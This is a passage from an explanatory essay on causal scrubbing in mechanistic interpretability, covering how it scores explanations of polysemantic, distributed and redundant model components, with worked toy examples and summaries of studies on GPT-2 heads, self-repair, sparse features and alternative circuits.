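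Interference averages zero and is uncorrelated with the useful terms, so the loss is the squared error of the useful terms plus the average square of the interference, which is 4c²d². Resampling moves the interference errors to different inputs but changes neither quantity. In our example, 1% of inputs still get an error of 20, so the average loss stays at 4.

With shuffled labels, the loss would be 40. Different hypotheses would get these scores:

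| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron tracks x₁ and nothing else matters | 22 | 50% |
| x₁ term explained, x₂ term left connected, interference resampled | 4 | 100% |
| Both useful terms explained, interference resampled | 4 | 100% |
| Both useful terms explained, interference split into two halves and each half resampled separately | 2 | 106% |

The complaint holds for the hypothesis in the top row, which scores 50% even though its claim about x₁ is true. But the researcher can withdraw the false claim that nothing else matters, as with the network that adds four digits. Once the researcher rewrites the neuron's output as a sum, the x₂ term can stay connected without an explanation, and the score rises to 100%.

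The bottom row shows a problem that Redwood Research points out. The noise in two independent halves partly cancels, so the scrubbed model has less noise than the real one and seems to perform better. This apparent improvement could hide a real gap elsewhere in the explanation. In the parenthesis experiment, splitting a head's input into separately sampled terms raised the score for a similar reason.

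### When interference isn't just noise

This solution depends on scoring by average loss. The scrubbed model makes its interference errors on different inputs from the original model, so a measure that compares individual answers would count nearly all of them as discrepancies.

The solution also fails if the rest of the model compensates for the interference. Suppose another component detects when both variables are nonzero and subtracts 2x₁x₂ from the output, so that the original model's loss is 0. If the test resamples the neuron's interference but not the correction, the two come from different inputs and no longer cancel, and the loss rises to 8. The score would be 78%, and to raise it the researcher would have to add the correction to the hypothesis.

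That loss of points seems fair. If the model has machinery for cancelling its own errors, an explanation that treats those errors as random leaves that machinery out. Redwood Research treats this as a strength of the test. A high score for the expanded hypothesis is evidence that the model tolerates the interference and doesn't exploit a relationship between the variables that the researcher has overlooked.

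We don't know whether interference in large language models is this simple. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic structure is not random. Features with odd combinations of meanings recur across models with different architectures and training, and they influence behaviour systematically. This finding makes it riskier to assume that interference is noise, but it doesn't show that later layers correct for it, since similar training data could produce the same overlaps in many models without any of them using the overlaps.

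### The price of separating the functions

The same strategy applies to real models, which have many neurons and many features. The researcher copies the relevant neurons once for each feature, gives each copy a single role, and puts everything else in a residual term. The explanation then has to be as large as the model would be if every part had only one function. A neuron that combined 100 variables in the same way as our example would have 100 useful terms and 4,950 interference terms. The researcher could put all the interference in one residual term but would still have to describe the 100 useful terms.

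Redwood Research accepted this drawback and found it hard to see how any method could avoid it. A complete account of a neuron with 100 functions has to cover all 100. Finding them is the greater difficulty. In the toy model, we can read the useful terms off the formula, but we have no such formula for a language model. Redwood says that causal scrubbing can test a proposed separation of functions but can't discover one.

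### What a low score can mean

The dataset largely determines whether a component's other functions affect the score. If x₂ is zero on every input, the test has no other value of x₂ to swap in. The hypothesis that the neuron tracks only x₁ then scores 100%, even though the neuron would also respond to x₂ on other inputs. A low score on such a narrow dataset therefore can't be due to the neuron's response to x₂. This holds only if the replacement inputs come from the same dataset. Inputs from general text would activate functions that the task never uses.

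On a broad dataset, the same hypothesis gets 50%. The score correctly shows that the hypothesis does not fully explain the neuron, but it is not evidence against the claim about x₁. The researcher can narrow the dataset, leave the other function connected, or explain it.

A component can also have a single function that the researcher has described badly. If someone claims that our neuron registers only whether x₁ is positive, the test will swap zeros with negative values, although their squares differ. This hypothesis scores 47% even when x₂ is always zero, so polysemanticity does not explain the low score.

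The similar scores of 50% and 47% have different causes, which we can distinguish by changing the dataset. If the score recovers when we remove the inputs on which other functions are active, the description was probably true but partial. If it stays low, the description is probably wrong. Both problems seem to occur for induction heads. Redwood's refinements mostly improved the description of one function, while the parroting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found may be another function.

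### A head that seemed to have several jobs

Attention head L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small seemed to do different things in different experiments. In the indirect object task, it is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. On repeated random tokens, it suppresses the token that came next the first time, which is the opposite of what an induction head does. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) argues that both behaviours are examples of one general function.

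Their account has three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be "love", copying it from the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The researchers studied the head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so its other functions had a good chance of appearing. They found that the head's weights fit the account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In an idealised test of the attention weights, the head attended most strongly to the predicted token itself in 96% of cases.

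To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything except copy suppression. The head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, and they restricted it in two ways:

- They kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly just before the head, and replaced the others with averages.
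- From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

They then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the intact model. They set 0% recovery at the divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The head recovered 76.9% with both restrictions, 95.2% when they restricted only which tokens it could draw on, and 81.1% when they restricted only what it could do with those tokens.

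On other measures, the account recovered 82% of the head's effect on average loss, but only 45% when the researchers averaged the absolute change in loss on each prediction. They attribute the low figure mainly to the many predictions on which the head isn't very useful. These restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other late heads, which aren't known for copy suppression, so 77% is less impressive than it would be if a wrong description scored close to zero.

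The general account also leaves out how the head detects what the model is predicting. The ablation used the model's real predictions to select tokens, but left the head's attention to those tokens unchanged. A more specific hypothesis is that the head detects a predicted token through its unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention scores using only this direction, they recovered just 25%, even though they didn't restrict the head's output.

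They raised this to 61% by counting related words as matches, because the head also suppresses "prison" after "prisons", and by fitting a scaling factor and a bias for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the improved version contains about 100,000 fitted numbers, and it is hard to call all of them part of a human explanation. In the debate published by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, gave a figure of 30–40% for the more specific explanation.

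The drop from 77% may come partly from cases of copy suppression that the hypothesis missed, rather than from another function of the head. Among 6,000 predictions, McDougall and colleagues found 57 on which the 61% version differed substantially from the original model. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than such words make up in ordinary text. This suggests that the hypothesis missed cases involving names in particular. In a sample of the predictions on which the head helped most, 80% met their definition of copy suppression.

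The evidence therefore points mainly to one function with a poorly understood trigger, although it doesn't exclude smaller ones. The same appendix says that the head "has other important functions". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing admit in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that they believed the more specific hypothesis for a long time because they had run only experiments that agreed with it. They discovered the problem when they removed everything else from the head's input, which is the kind of intervention that causal scrubbing requires.

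These figures are not causal scrubbing scores, because the general test replaced activations with averages and covered only the head's direct effect. Still, the case shows that a component can look polysemantic because nobody has found the right description. A researcher who had studied L10H7 only on names might have blamed a low score on unrelated functions, when it would have been better to form a more general hypothesis.

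### Do sparse features solve the problem?

Many researchers have stopped using neurons and heads as the basic units of explanation. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features plus an error term, much as Redwood did by hand for the one-neuron model. If French and chess have separate features, a researcher can test the claim about French without disturbing the chess feature.

The error is the weak point because, in sparse autoencoders, it contains information that the model uses. This explains the large drop in performance that Bushnaq estimated. In the one-neuron model, the residual term contains only noise, so we can resample it without raising the loss. Some methods keep the autoencoder's error in the explanation as an extra node, which prevents the drop in performance but leaves the error unexplained.

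Cross-layer transcoders are a newer variant whose features replace the computation of the MLP layers. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the company's best transcoder had 79 active features on average and reached 59% token accuracy, which is roughly the share of tokens on which the prediction stays the same after the replacement. On that reading, the features left out enough of the computation to change about four in ten predictions.

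Features that reproduce a model's behaviour can still misrepresent its mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matched the outputs but omitted the intermediate steps.

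Separating the functions also makes explanations much larger, as Redwood expected. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, sparse feature circuits, which connect autoencoder features into a graph, need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. By comparison, the circuit for the indirect object task had 26 heads. The larger graph may well be more accurate, but it is too large for a person to understand.

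Parameter decomposition writes the model's weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of simple parts, and tries to ensure that only a few parts matter on any given input. The weights that a neuron uses for French and for chess could then end up in different parts. A researcher working on the method raised a familiar problem in a comment on the February 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. In a large graph, one can usually switch off a set of parts whose effects cancel, leaving a small circuit that gives almost any desired result.

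The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded parts to switch off in order to maximise the loss. A circuit passes only if the discarded parts are harmless in every combination the adversary tries. With complete freedom, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so it must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs. This test, proposed as a way to separate a component's functions, is in some ways harsher than causal scrubbing, which picks its replacements at random.

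### Models trained to keep functions apart

Another option is to train models with less superposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, starts with dense weights and forces more and more of them to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The circuits for simple Python tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code.

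One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It uses one neuron that detects quotation marks, another that distinguishes the two types, and an attention head that copies the result to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other functions, but a researcher could realistically check them all. A circuit that counts nested brackets would be harder to check, since its six main channels have 283 connections.

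The separation is only partial. Only some nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution, and on harder tasks the models still spread concepts over nodes that also had other functions. Such models also need 100–1,000 times as much compute as similarly capable ordinary models, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

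Sparse weights may help only if the model learns to work with them during training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed weights from vision transformers after training. The resulting circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections, but individual neurons did not become systematically more selective.

Researchers still need a strict test of whether a component in a sparse circuit has the role they assign to it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* trained small sparse models on simple stories, then searched for the fewest nodes that could perform a task with everything else set to zero. Some nodes changed function when the rest of the model was removed. In one circuit, a node responded to female names with negative values, but in the full model it responded to male names with positive values. Another node classified sentences as questions only in the reduced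 circuit.

The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10. On prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", many of the circuits produced the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender, which works only if the two people have different genders. The full model also got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

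Although causal scrubbing can give a low score to a true account of one function of a polysemantic component, a lenient test can give a high score for a function that the component doesn't have. The post used zero ablation, and its author suspects that mean ablation would have produced larger but more faithful circuits. The post calls causal scrubbing a step in the right direction, though "possibly too strict". The OpenAI paper argues that full confidence in its circuits would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging circuits by causal scrubbing or a successor.

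### Does a component have a true number of functions?

All of these methods look for units with one function each, which assumes that we can count functions. Lawrence Chan questioned that assumption in February 2026 in *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*. If a model sorts pictures into red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes, we could say that it has two features, colour and shape, or four, one for each kind of object. If we had tested it on only 20 pictures, we could even describe it with 20 features, one for each picture.

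Chan thinks all of these descriptions can be useful. The colour and shape features may be the model's true primitives, the variables its algorithm uses. But if the model treats all red eggs alike, dividing the pictures into four groups means we only have to check four cases. Widening a sparse autoencoder might take it from two features to four and then to 20, even though the model hasn't changed.

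Even in small models, the primitives are hard to identify. In a network that does modular addition, researchers first described an MLP layer as multiplying two waves. Chan later suspected the layer did this by subtracting approximate squares, and further work found that it approximates an integral. Outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, Chan knows of no features that are definitely true primitives.

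Whether a component is polysemantic can therefore depend on which features we use. If we use the four kinds of object as features, a neuron that responds to red has two functions, one for eggs and one for cubes. If we use colour and shape, the same neuron has one function.

Causal scrubbing doesn't require a researcher to decide which features are the true ones, because it tests only which inputs are interchangeable. The four-object hypothesis lets the test replace the neuron's activation on a red egg with its activation on another red egg. The colour hypothesis also allows a replacement from a red cube. If the neuron responds only to red, both hypotheses score 100%, but the colour hypothesis does so with more swaps allowed. A researcher who begins with the four objects can therefore score 100% with a true but coarse account of the neuron, then use the extra swaps to find out whether its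 two apparent functions are really one.

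## Are distributed and redundant computations penalised unfairly?

A neuron that responds to both French and chess has two functions. Models also spread one function over several components. In distributed computation, many components each contribute a little. In redundant computation, several components do the same work, and any of them could largely replace another. Either way, a researcher can describe one component perfectly and still get a low score, because causal scrubbing scrambles every component that the hypothesis leaves out. Two invented examples show how such an omission affects the score.

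### Ten components that share a signal

In the first invented example, a model has ten components that all carry the same signal s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model outputs their average, which is s, the correct answer. A researcher finds three of the components and describes them correctly, but the hypothesis treats the other seven as irrelevant. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the values of those seven with values they take on other inputs.

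Suppose we measure performance by multiplying the output by s and averaging over inputs. The original model scores 1, because s × s is always 1, and it scores 0 when the labels are shuffled. In the scrubbed model, the three named components contribute 3/10. The other seven agree with s half the time, so they contribute nothing on average. The hypothesis therefore recovers 30% of the performance, which is the share of the components it names.

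Squared error gives higher scores. With shuffled labels, the output is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so the baseline error is (0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2. The original model's error is 0. The scrubbed model's error depends on how we draw the seven replacement values:

- If they all come from the same input, they match s half the time, and the output is right. Otherwise, all seven have the wrong sign, and the output is (3s − 7s) ÷ 10 = −0.4s. This is off by 1.4, and 1.4² = 1.96. The average error is 0.98, so the hypothesis recovers (2 − 0.98) ÷ 2 = 51%.
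- If each comes from its own input, they partly cancel. Their sum averages 0 and has a variance of 7, so the output is 0.3s plus noise with a variance of 7 ÷ 100 = 0.07. The missing 0.7s adds another 0.7² = 0.49 to the error. The total is 0.56, and the hypothesis recovers (2 − 0.56) ÷ 2 = 72%.

We could also check only whether the output has the right sign. If the seven values come from one input, they always determine the sign, so it is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If they come from separate inputs, the sign is right 86% of the time (counting ties as half right). If we instead set the seven to zero, the output is 0.3s and the sign is always right.

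| Treatment of the other seven | Output times s | Squared error | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from one other input | 30% | 51% | 0% |
| Values from separate inputs | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Set to zero | 30% | 75.5% | 100% |

The same partial explanation scores anywhere from 0% to 100%. The 30% is the easiest figure to defend, since each component supplies a tenth of the output. The 51% is barely better than the score of a program that always answered 0, which would have a squared error of 1 and recover 50%. Separate sampling tests a more specific hypothesis, but it gives the higher score here because the stray signals partly cancel, as they did in the parenthesis experiment.

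The penalty for distributed computation is not obviously unfair. Seven components are irrelevant under the hypothesis, but they supply 70% of the output, so the hypothesis loses 70 points on the simplest measure.

### A missing duplicate and a misinformed one

The second invented example reduces the model with twin circuits to two components, A and B. Both carry x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the larger of their two values. The researcher includes A in the explanation but leaves out B.

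If we set B to zero, the output is the larger of x and 0, which is x, so accuracy stays at 100%. If we resample B instead, accuracy falls to 75%, as it did with the twin circuits. That is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy, so the hypothesis recovers 50%.

A is therefore sufficient when B is set to zero, but not when B is resampled. Zero happens to be the one value at which B has no influence on the output. If the model instead output the smaller of the two values, setting B to zero would force every answer to 0 and reduce accuracy to 50%, while resampling B would still give 75%.

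Deleting activations can also change a model's output more than replacing them with values from other inputs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while inserting their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so the model needed them to be on but got no information about each question from them.

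*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses nearly the same model as our second example. Two nodes, A and B, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. When the nodes outside the explanation are set to 0, three explanations fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between A alone and B alone, because the two nodes are interchangeable. Setting each node to 1 in turn rules out both. If we force A to 1, the model always outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts that the output will still follow the input. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the explanation with both nodes passes both checks. Resampling includes the same kind of check, since it sets the omitted node to 1 in half of the runs.

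The argument for the penalty is that the model uses B. Someone who believed only A mattered might edit A to stop the model from outputting 1, and would fail. Leaving B out of the explanation is an error about this model, even though A alone would be enough in a model without B.

The argument against the penalty is that a score of 50% doesn't show that the researcher described A correctly. As with the network that adds four digits, an error can lower the score as much as an omission. A hypothesis that names both components but wrongly claims that B carries some unrelated property of the input also scores 50%. Here too, the first researcher can recover the lost points by leaving B connected.

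### Is the duplicate active or waiting?

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosophy of causation to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw at a time suggests that neither was a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if Suzy's had missed.

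Causal scrubbing treats overdetermination and idle backups differently. Our component B is a case of overdetermination, and leaving it out of the explanation halves the score. Leaving out a backup that is idle on all ordinary inputs doesn't lower the score, because the test replaces the backup's output with its output on another ordinary input, where it is also idle, and the named component still performs the computation. So the complaint that the test penalises researchers for missing unused backups is mistaken, as long as the backups really are unused.

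Mueller questioned how often true overdetermination occurs, where several components simultaneously cause the same effect. The effects of components usually add up, as in our first example, so each has a measurable effect of its own. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) searched the indirect object circuit for connections that combine like logic gates. It found both OR gates, which resemble our second example, and "adder" gates, which resemble the first. The OR gates mostly joined functions in nearby layers, while the adders covered the longest distances and often included MLP outputs.

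### Backup heads and self-repair

The first evidence of compensation in language models came from the indirect object circuit, where eight backup name movers copy the right name if the regular ones stop working. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally make the most likely token less likely. The models were trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't depend on dropout, which Redwood assumed in its example of a module that takes over when another outputs zero.

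In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text, one attention head at a time, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. A head's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is resampled and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

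They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was imperfect and noisy. For a single head, it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They identified two mechanisms:

- Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining logits grow. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, but warn against treating the figure as precise.
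- Some later neurons partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Neither mechanism requires a dedicated spare component. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models have mechanisms for self-repair, but came to suspect that much of the effect is a by-product of other mechanisms. They ask whether a head with a large direct effect whose loss is perfectly repaired is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, which ablating that head alone can't settle.

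Backup components are less likely to distort the results of causal scrubbing than those of single ablations, because a backup that the hypothesis doesn't name receives a different input and can't respond to the damage. Named components and the final normalisation can still compensate, so omitting some parts from the hypothesis will reduce measured performance by less than those parts normally contribute.

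Later research has tested whether the compensating parts are idle until other parts are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined this in GPT-2 small, and its results are consistent with idle backups. It first ranked the intact model's heads by how much damage removing each one did. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 94% when the three main name movers were removed and the heads were ranked by how much more they now mattered.

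Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree with that picture. They asked four models with 7–9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that supplied about half of the preference for the right verdict. They then turned this signal down in steps, from its normal value (+1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured what later components contributed at each step. A spare that switches on in an emergency should do nothing at first and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

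contribution = constant + slope × signal

Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component opposed the verdict more as the signal got stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Weakening the signal makes them oppose the verdict less, which looks like repair. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This needn't contradict the 30% estimate, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shrink the residual stream.

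If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the compensating components belong in a complete explanation, because they already respond to the signal in the intact model. But the evidence for large models comes from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers selected components whose output weights favour or suppress truth-related words.

Other research suggests that opposition is normal in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens on nearly all tokens without any ablation, and the strength of the correction depends on what the previous layer wrote. If a hypothesis named one layer and omitted the next, causal scrubbing would combine the first layer's output with a correction computed for a different text. GPT-2 doesn't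 have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the low scores of the indirect object circuit.

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how much we remove. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits. About half of this, 0.51, came from a broad response across other heads and MLP layers. With twenty or more heads deleted, that response was at least twice as large as the contribution from released suppression heads.

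### Several circuits for one behaviour

If a model contains duplicate mechanisms, two researchers can find different circuits that work equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed this in networks small enough to search thoroughly, where several circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error. *ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) found that circuits from artificial networks agreed completely when there was a single copy of each mechanism, but with two or more copies, the least similar pair of the best circuits shared only a third of their combined components.

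Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives in GPT-2. They found one circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each gave the right name on every prompt. Over 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

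Our first example shows why this can happen. If only the sign of the output matters and we delete whatever the circuit leaves out, any combination of one or more of the ten components is enough, which gives 1,023 perfect circuits. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version. When an answer depends on a sum of many small contributions, many different subsets give nearly the same total, and small differences in the total don't change the answer.

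They conclude that a model has many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. But most of their tests set the omitted connections to zero, and their results are a reason for caution. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works alone but not alongside the rest of a damaged model.

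The smallest circuit found is even more suspicious. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head L10H7, and from that head to the output. Alone, it picks the right name 87% of the time. In the intact model, L10H7 attends to the right name and lowers its logit, which should make the model less accurate. In the reduced model, the head's queries and keys receive nothing, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly and suppresses the wrong name, "John", more than the right one, "Mary", because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit succeeds by a method that the full model doesn't use.

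Resampling makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, an automated method that removes unimportant connections, several times, changing only the order in which it considered the heads. When they replaced removed connections with zeros, 4% of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. When they used values from altered prompts instead, the share rose to 29%.

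Suppose two circuits have no components in common, and each supposedly determines the answer regardless of which inputs the rest of the model receives. If the first circuit receives an input whose answer is "yes" and the second receives one whose answer is "no", the two explanations predict different answers, so they can't both be true. Zero ablation never produces this conflict, because it always zeroes one of the circuits. A test that resamples omitted components separately does produce it, so it can't give both explanations a perfect score. In our second example, A alone and B alone both score 100% under deletion and 50% under resampling.

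Circuits can also contain different connections and still be the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five models that were copying repeated sequences, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits' connections differed, but those found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers think that connections are often equally dispensable to the search method, and that tiny differences in the data then decide which ones it keeps. Similarly, the 11 connections common to all 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits were enough for over 90% accuracy.

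Whether a computation appears redundant also depends on how close the model is to changing its answer. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, and the answer often changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but only 4 of the other 13. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the data.

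### Grouping or listing the duplicates

Researchers can recover the lost points in both invented examples by adding the missing components to the hypothesis. The appendix by Redwood Research says they can either merge the components into one node, so that the test draws all their values from the same input, or list each one as a separate node, so that the test draws their values separately. Whether the hypothesis is "the ten components together hold s" or "each of the ten holds s", the test may swap values only between inputs with the same s, so every component keeps the right value and the score is 100%. The same method works for A and B.

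The choice matters when the components aren't exact copies. Suppose A holds x + n and B holds x − n, where n is some other property of the input, and the model averages them. The merged hypothesis scores 100%, because the test draws both values from the same input and n cancels, leaving x. The separate hypothesis scores less than 100%, because neither component holds x alone. The test draws their values from different inputs, so the two values of n differ and the output is wrong.

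Both methods require the researcher to find the duplicates first. Deleting components one at a time can miss them, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Yavuz's 12 neurons had 4,096 subsets, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. One shortcut is to remove the known components and see which others become important, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did. Mueller recommends also activating components that are normally inactive to see whether they produce the behaviour. This test would reveal A and B in our second example.

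Even a complete list may be too long to be useful. If 1,000 components each supplied 0.1% of the signal in our first example, a researcher would have to describe 950 of them correctly to recover 95% on the simplest measure. A hypothesis that covered only the 50 clearest would score 5%, even if it described them all correctly. This kind of spread may have contributed to the indirect object circuit's scores of 50% and 22%, since Variengien concluded that many more routes matter than the circuit includes. Merging all 1,000 components into one node would raise the score to 100%, but if they made up most of the model, a researcher would learn little more than that the model somehow computes s.

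A researcher can give a shorter description if all the components write the signal in the same direction of the residual stream. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model in which disabling any single unit for a grammatical feature changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, because many units carried the feature. It recommends removing the shared direction, which removes the feature from all of them at once. Causal scrubbing allows a similar claim, because the researcher can split an activation into the part along one direction and the rest, and treat only the first part as important. One direction can then replace a list of 1,000 components. If the components encode the signal in different directions, or pass it on at different stages of the computation, the researcher has to describe each group separately.

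## How else could a partly right explanation be given credit?

Researchers rarely find every copy of a mechanism or every function of a neuron, so most explanations are partial. Causal scrubbing lowers the score for the unexplained parts or, if researchers leave them connected, gives a score that doesn't show how much is missing. Other tests are meant to grade partial explanations more informatively. Some allow approximate swaps, some check the explanation's predictions, some weigh performance against size, and some measure the unexplained part directly.

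The network that adds four digits is useful for comparing these tests because we know how it works. Node A holds the sum of the first two digits, and node B holds the sum of the last two.

### Approximate swaps

Causal scrubbing requires swapped values to match exactly. To relax this rule, Redwood Research has worked on a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns each possible swap a probability instead of allowing or forbidding it. Swaps between strings with 50% and 51% open parentheses could then be common, and swaps between strings with 50% and 90% rare.

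Suppose a component holds the share of open parentheses in a string, and the model outputs that share. We have 1,024 strings whose shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no two the same. If we score the output by squared error, the original loss is 0, and shuffling the labels gives a loss of about 0.167. The false hypotheses in this table say that the component tracks some unrelated quantity, which also differs between all the strings:

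| Claim about the component | Permitted swaps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| True | Exact matches only | 100% |
| False | Exact matches only | 100% |
| True | The 20 closest strings | Over 99.9% |
| True | Any string within 0.1 | 98% |
| False | The 20 closest strings on the wrong quantity | 5% |
| False | Keep the original 90% of the time, otherwise any string | 90% |

With exact matching, no string has a partner to swap with, so the true and false claims both score 100%. Swapping strings with nearby values lowers the false claim's score and barely changes the true one's. It also gives credit to a claim that is only roughly right. A component that held the share to within 0.1 would fail an exact test but do well on one that treated nearby values as interchangeable.

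The last row shows how this freedom could benefit a false hypothesis, which can get any score by making swaps rare enough. Redwood Research's idea of limiting how far a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps would help. Swaps have 10 bits of randomness when the string is chosen freely from 1,024, 4.3 bits when it is chosen from 20, and only 1.5 bits under the hypothesis in the last row. But if the rule required at least 4 bits, a false hypothesis could still keep the original string 69% of the time and score 69%.

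Because the probabilities can change gradually, a computer could search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, the method used to train the networks. The main difficulty is combining two hypotheses. In the ordinary version, Redwood Research defines the combination as the hypothesis that permits a swap only if both originals do. If one hypothesis is that a component registers whether the first number is above 3, and the other is that it registers whether the second number is, the combination permits swaps only between inputs that match on both.

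There is no equally obvious rule for combining probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses would each replace an activation with its value on input P, Q or R. One chooses these inputs with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. We could multiply the two probabilities for each input and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives Q 43%. We could also take the smaller of the two and rescale, which gives Q 60%. Redwood saw several options and didn't know which was the most principled. The choice matters because, in Redwood's proposed defence against false explanations, an adversary adds details to a hypothesis, and those details have to be combined with it.

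### Predicting the effect of a swap

Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that shouldn't change anything. An interchange intervention also makes swaps that should change the answer, and checks whether it changes as the explanation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* builds a general theory of explanation around this kind of test. On the network that adds four digits, it works like this:

1. Run the network on a base input, say 1, 2, 3, 4. A holds 3, B holds 7, and the output is 10.
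2. Run it on a source input, say 5, 0, 9, 2. A now holds 5.
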